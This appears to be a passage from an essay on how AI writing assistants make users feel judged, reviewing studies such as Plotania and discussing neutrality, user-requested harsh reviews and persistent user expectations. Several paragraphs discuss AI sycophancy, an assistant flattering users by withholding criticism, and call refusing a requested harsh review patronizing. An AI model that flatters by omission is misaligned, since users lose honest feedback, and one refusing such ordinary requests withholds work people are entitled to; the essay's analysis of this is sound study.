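Some writing tools deliberately show writers who is judging their work. *Plotania*, a 2026 paper by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, describes a fiction editor with AI readers that comment while the author writes, such as a "Ruthless Reviewer" that checks plots against publication standards and a "Casual Reader" that reacts as an ordinary reader might. Twenty hobbyist and emerging writers, all with experience of AI writing tools, wrote a story in four 12-minute sessions, two with AI readers and two without. The researchers separately varied whether a panel showed how much of the text the AI had contributed.

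Hu and colleagues report in their summary that AI readers made writers more aware of their audience but lowered their sense of creative control. The results don't establish either effect, because neither measure differed reliably between the versions of the editor. With AI readers and no panel, awareness averaged 4.75 on a seven-point scale, 0.42 points higher than with neither feature, and the sense of control was 0.12 points lower (5.19 against 5.31). They accept that their study had almost no chance of detecting effects as small as those they saw on creative control. Writers also reported less creative flow with AI readers (5.05 against 5.85), but a study of 20 people is weak evidence of that too.

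The interviews are more relevant to the conjecture. After an AI reader called one writer's plot "overly dense", the writer paused four times while writing to check the pacing. Another expected the Ruthless Reviewer's suggestions to "continue influencing how I construct narrative structure". Hu and colleagues conclude that AI readers can become internalized writing coaches. Two people in a 90-minute session are weak evidence, and one of them was only predicting an effect. They had also learned about pacing and structure, which doesn't require dropping an unpopular idea. A third writer loved the Casual Reader because it reduced the pressure of writing and gave them confidence, much like the inviting audience Elbow recommended.

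The panel gave some writers another judgment to worry about. One writer, who had put 300 to 400 words into the outline, was annoyed that the panel attributed more of the story to the AI. Another worried that reviewers on publishing platforms would reach the same conclusion. Writers who saw only the panel used the AI slightly less often than writers who had neither feature. Developers who want users to feel less judged should therefore be careful about adding scores, even ones meant to reassure people that the work is theirs.

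Professional writers may want an assistant to help them develop rather than approve of their work. In *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 19 writers wrote short passages with two AI tools, one of which imitated their style using samples of their writing, and discussed the experience in interviews. They wanted to preserve their own voices and found various ways to do so. For them, authenticity depended more on the experience of writing than on how the finished text sounded. They liked the personalized tool but thought personalization should help them develop as writers as well as produce text. In a separate survey, 30 keen readers couldn't distinguish AI-assisted passages from ones the writers had written alone.

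A tool can imitate a writer's style well enough to satisfy readers and still interfere with the part of the work she values. An assistant that treats her earlier work as the standard might also discourage her from changing. Hwang and colleagues cite a study in which writers strongly preferred choosing among several AI suggestions to accepting one finished text. This gives some support for offering more than one position. But these writers were worried about their voices, and a writer could preserve hers while leaving out every opinion she expects an assistant to dislike.

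### When saying nothing is a signal

Neutrality doesn't remove an assistant's influence over what seems acceptable. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is "itself a form of agenda" because it favours the status quo. If an assistant condemns slavery but stays neutral on euthanasia, users can also infer which questions it treats as open to reasonable disagreement, a boundary set by its developer. OpenAI also wants the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong the evidence for it is. A summary that follows this rule might give the student's proposal to close the library one sentence, since few people support it.

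An article in Lawfare raises a similar concern about Anthropic's constitution. It counts at least 14 competing values that Claude has to weigh, and argues that the company "has made a choice" about whose ethics to adopt. Anthropic could hardly avoid choosing, since any reply includes some considerations and leaves out others. Developers can still give users less reason to read a judgment into an assistant's silence. If an assistant praises strong paragraphs without being asked, users will take its silence about the others as criticism, so a rule against unrequested verdicts has to cover praise as well.

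The opposite danger is that an assistant flatters people by withholding criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so the student might think an assistant that silently tidied her paragraph had endorsed it. The difference between an honest reply and flattery can be small. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an opinion on a supposed haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. The approved reply praises it at length, suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional syllable pattern, "which is perfectly fine". The reply that counts as flattery contains similar praise but doesn't mention the pattern. Developers could test for withheld criticism by planting errors in drafts and counting how many each version of an assistant points out. If a less judgmental version pointed out fewer errors, it would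 also have become less honest.

### Users who want a judge, and guesses that persist

Some people want an assistant to judge their work. Before building Plotania, Hu and colleagues interviewed ten experienced fiction writers, and nine wanted AI to simulate readers. One writer found AI's suggestions too gentle and wanted sharper language that would help identify problems. OpenAI generally lets users override its defaults, so an assistant should usually comply when someone asks it to "roast" them. Refusing an adult who wants a harsh review would be patronizing.

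People can internalize a judge they chose themselves, as the writer who expected to keep following the Ruthless Reviewer shows. A novelist may want that for plot structure. For a political opinion, the assistant could give the verdict the user requested, explain the standard it used, and return to its normal behaviour in the next conversation. A user who wants permanent severity could still choose it in the settings.

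The hardest problem for every proposal is that people's guesses about what an assistant will approve of may not change when the assistant does, because they won't see a better response to an argument they never share. For example, OpenAI announced four changes to the tone or style of its Instant models between late January and mid-March 2026, including one meant to reduce unnecessary caveats. Someone who had stopped showing ChatGPT blunt arguments the year before might not have noticed the changes.

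An assistant could reach her indirectly, by how it responds to blunt claims on subjects she does bring up. It could also occasionally invite her to paste in an argument she thinks it would dislike. If she accepted and got useful criticism of her evidence, she might revise her guess about what it dislikes. But if she has been attributing her classmates' disapproval to the assistant, changing the assistant won't help her.
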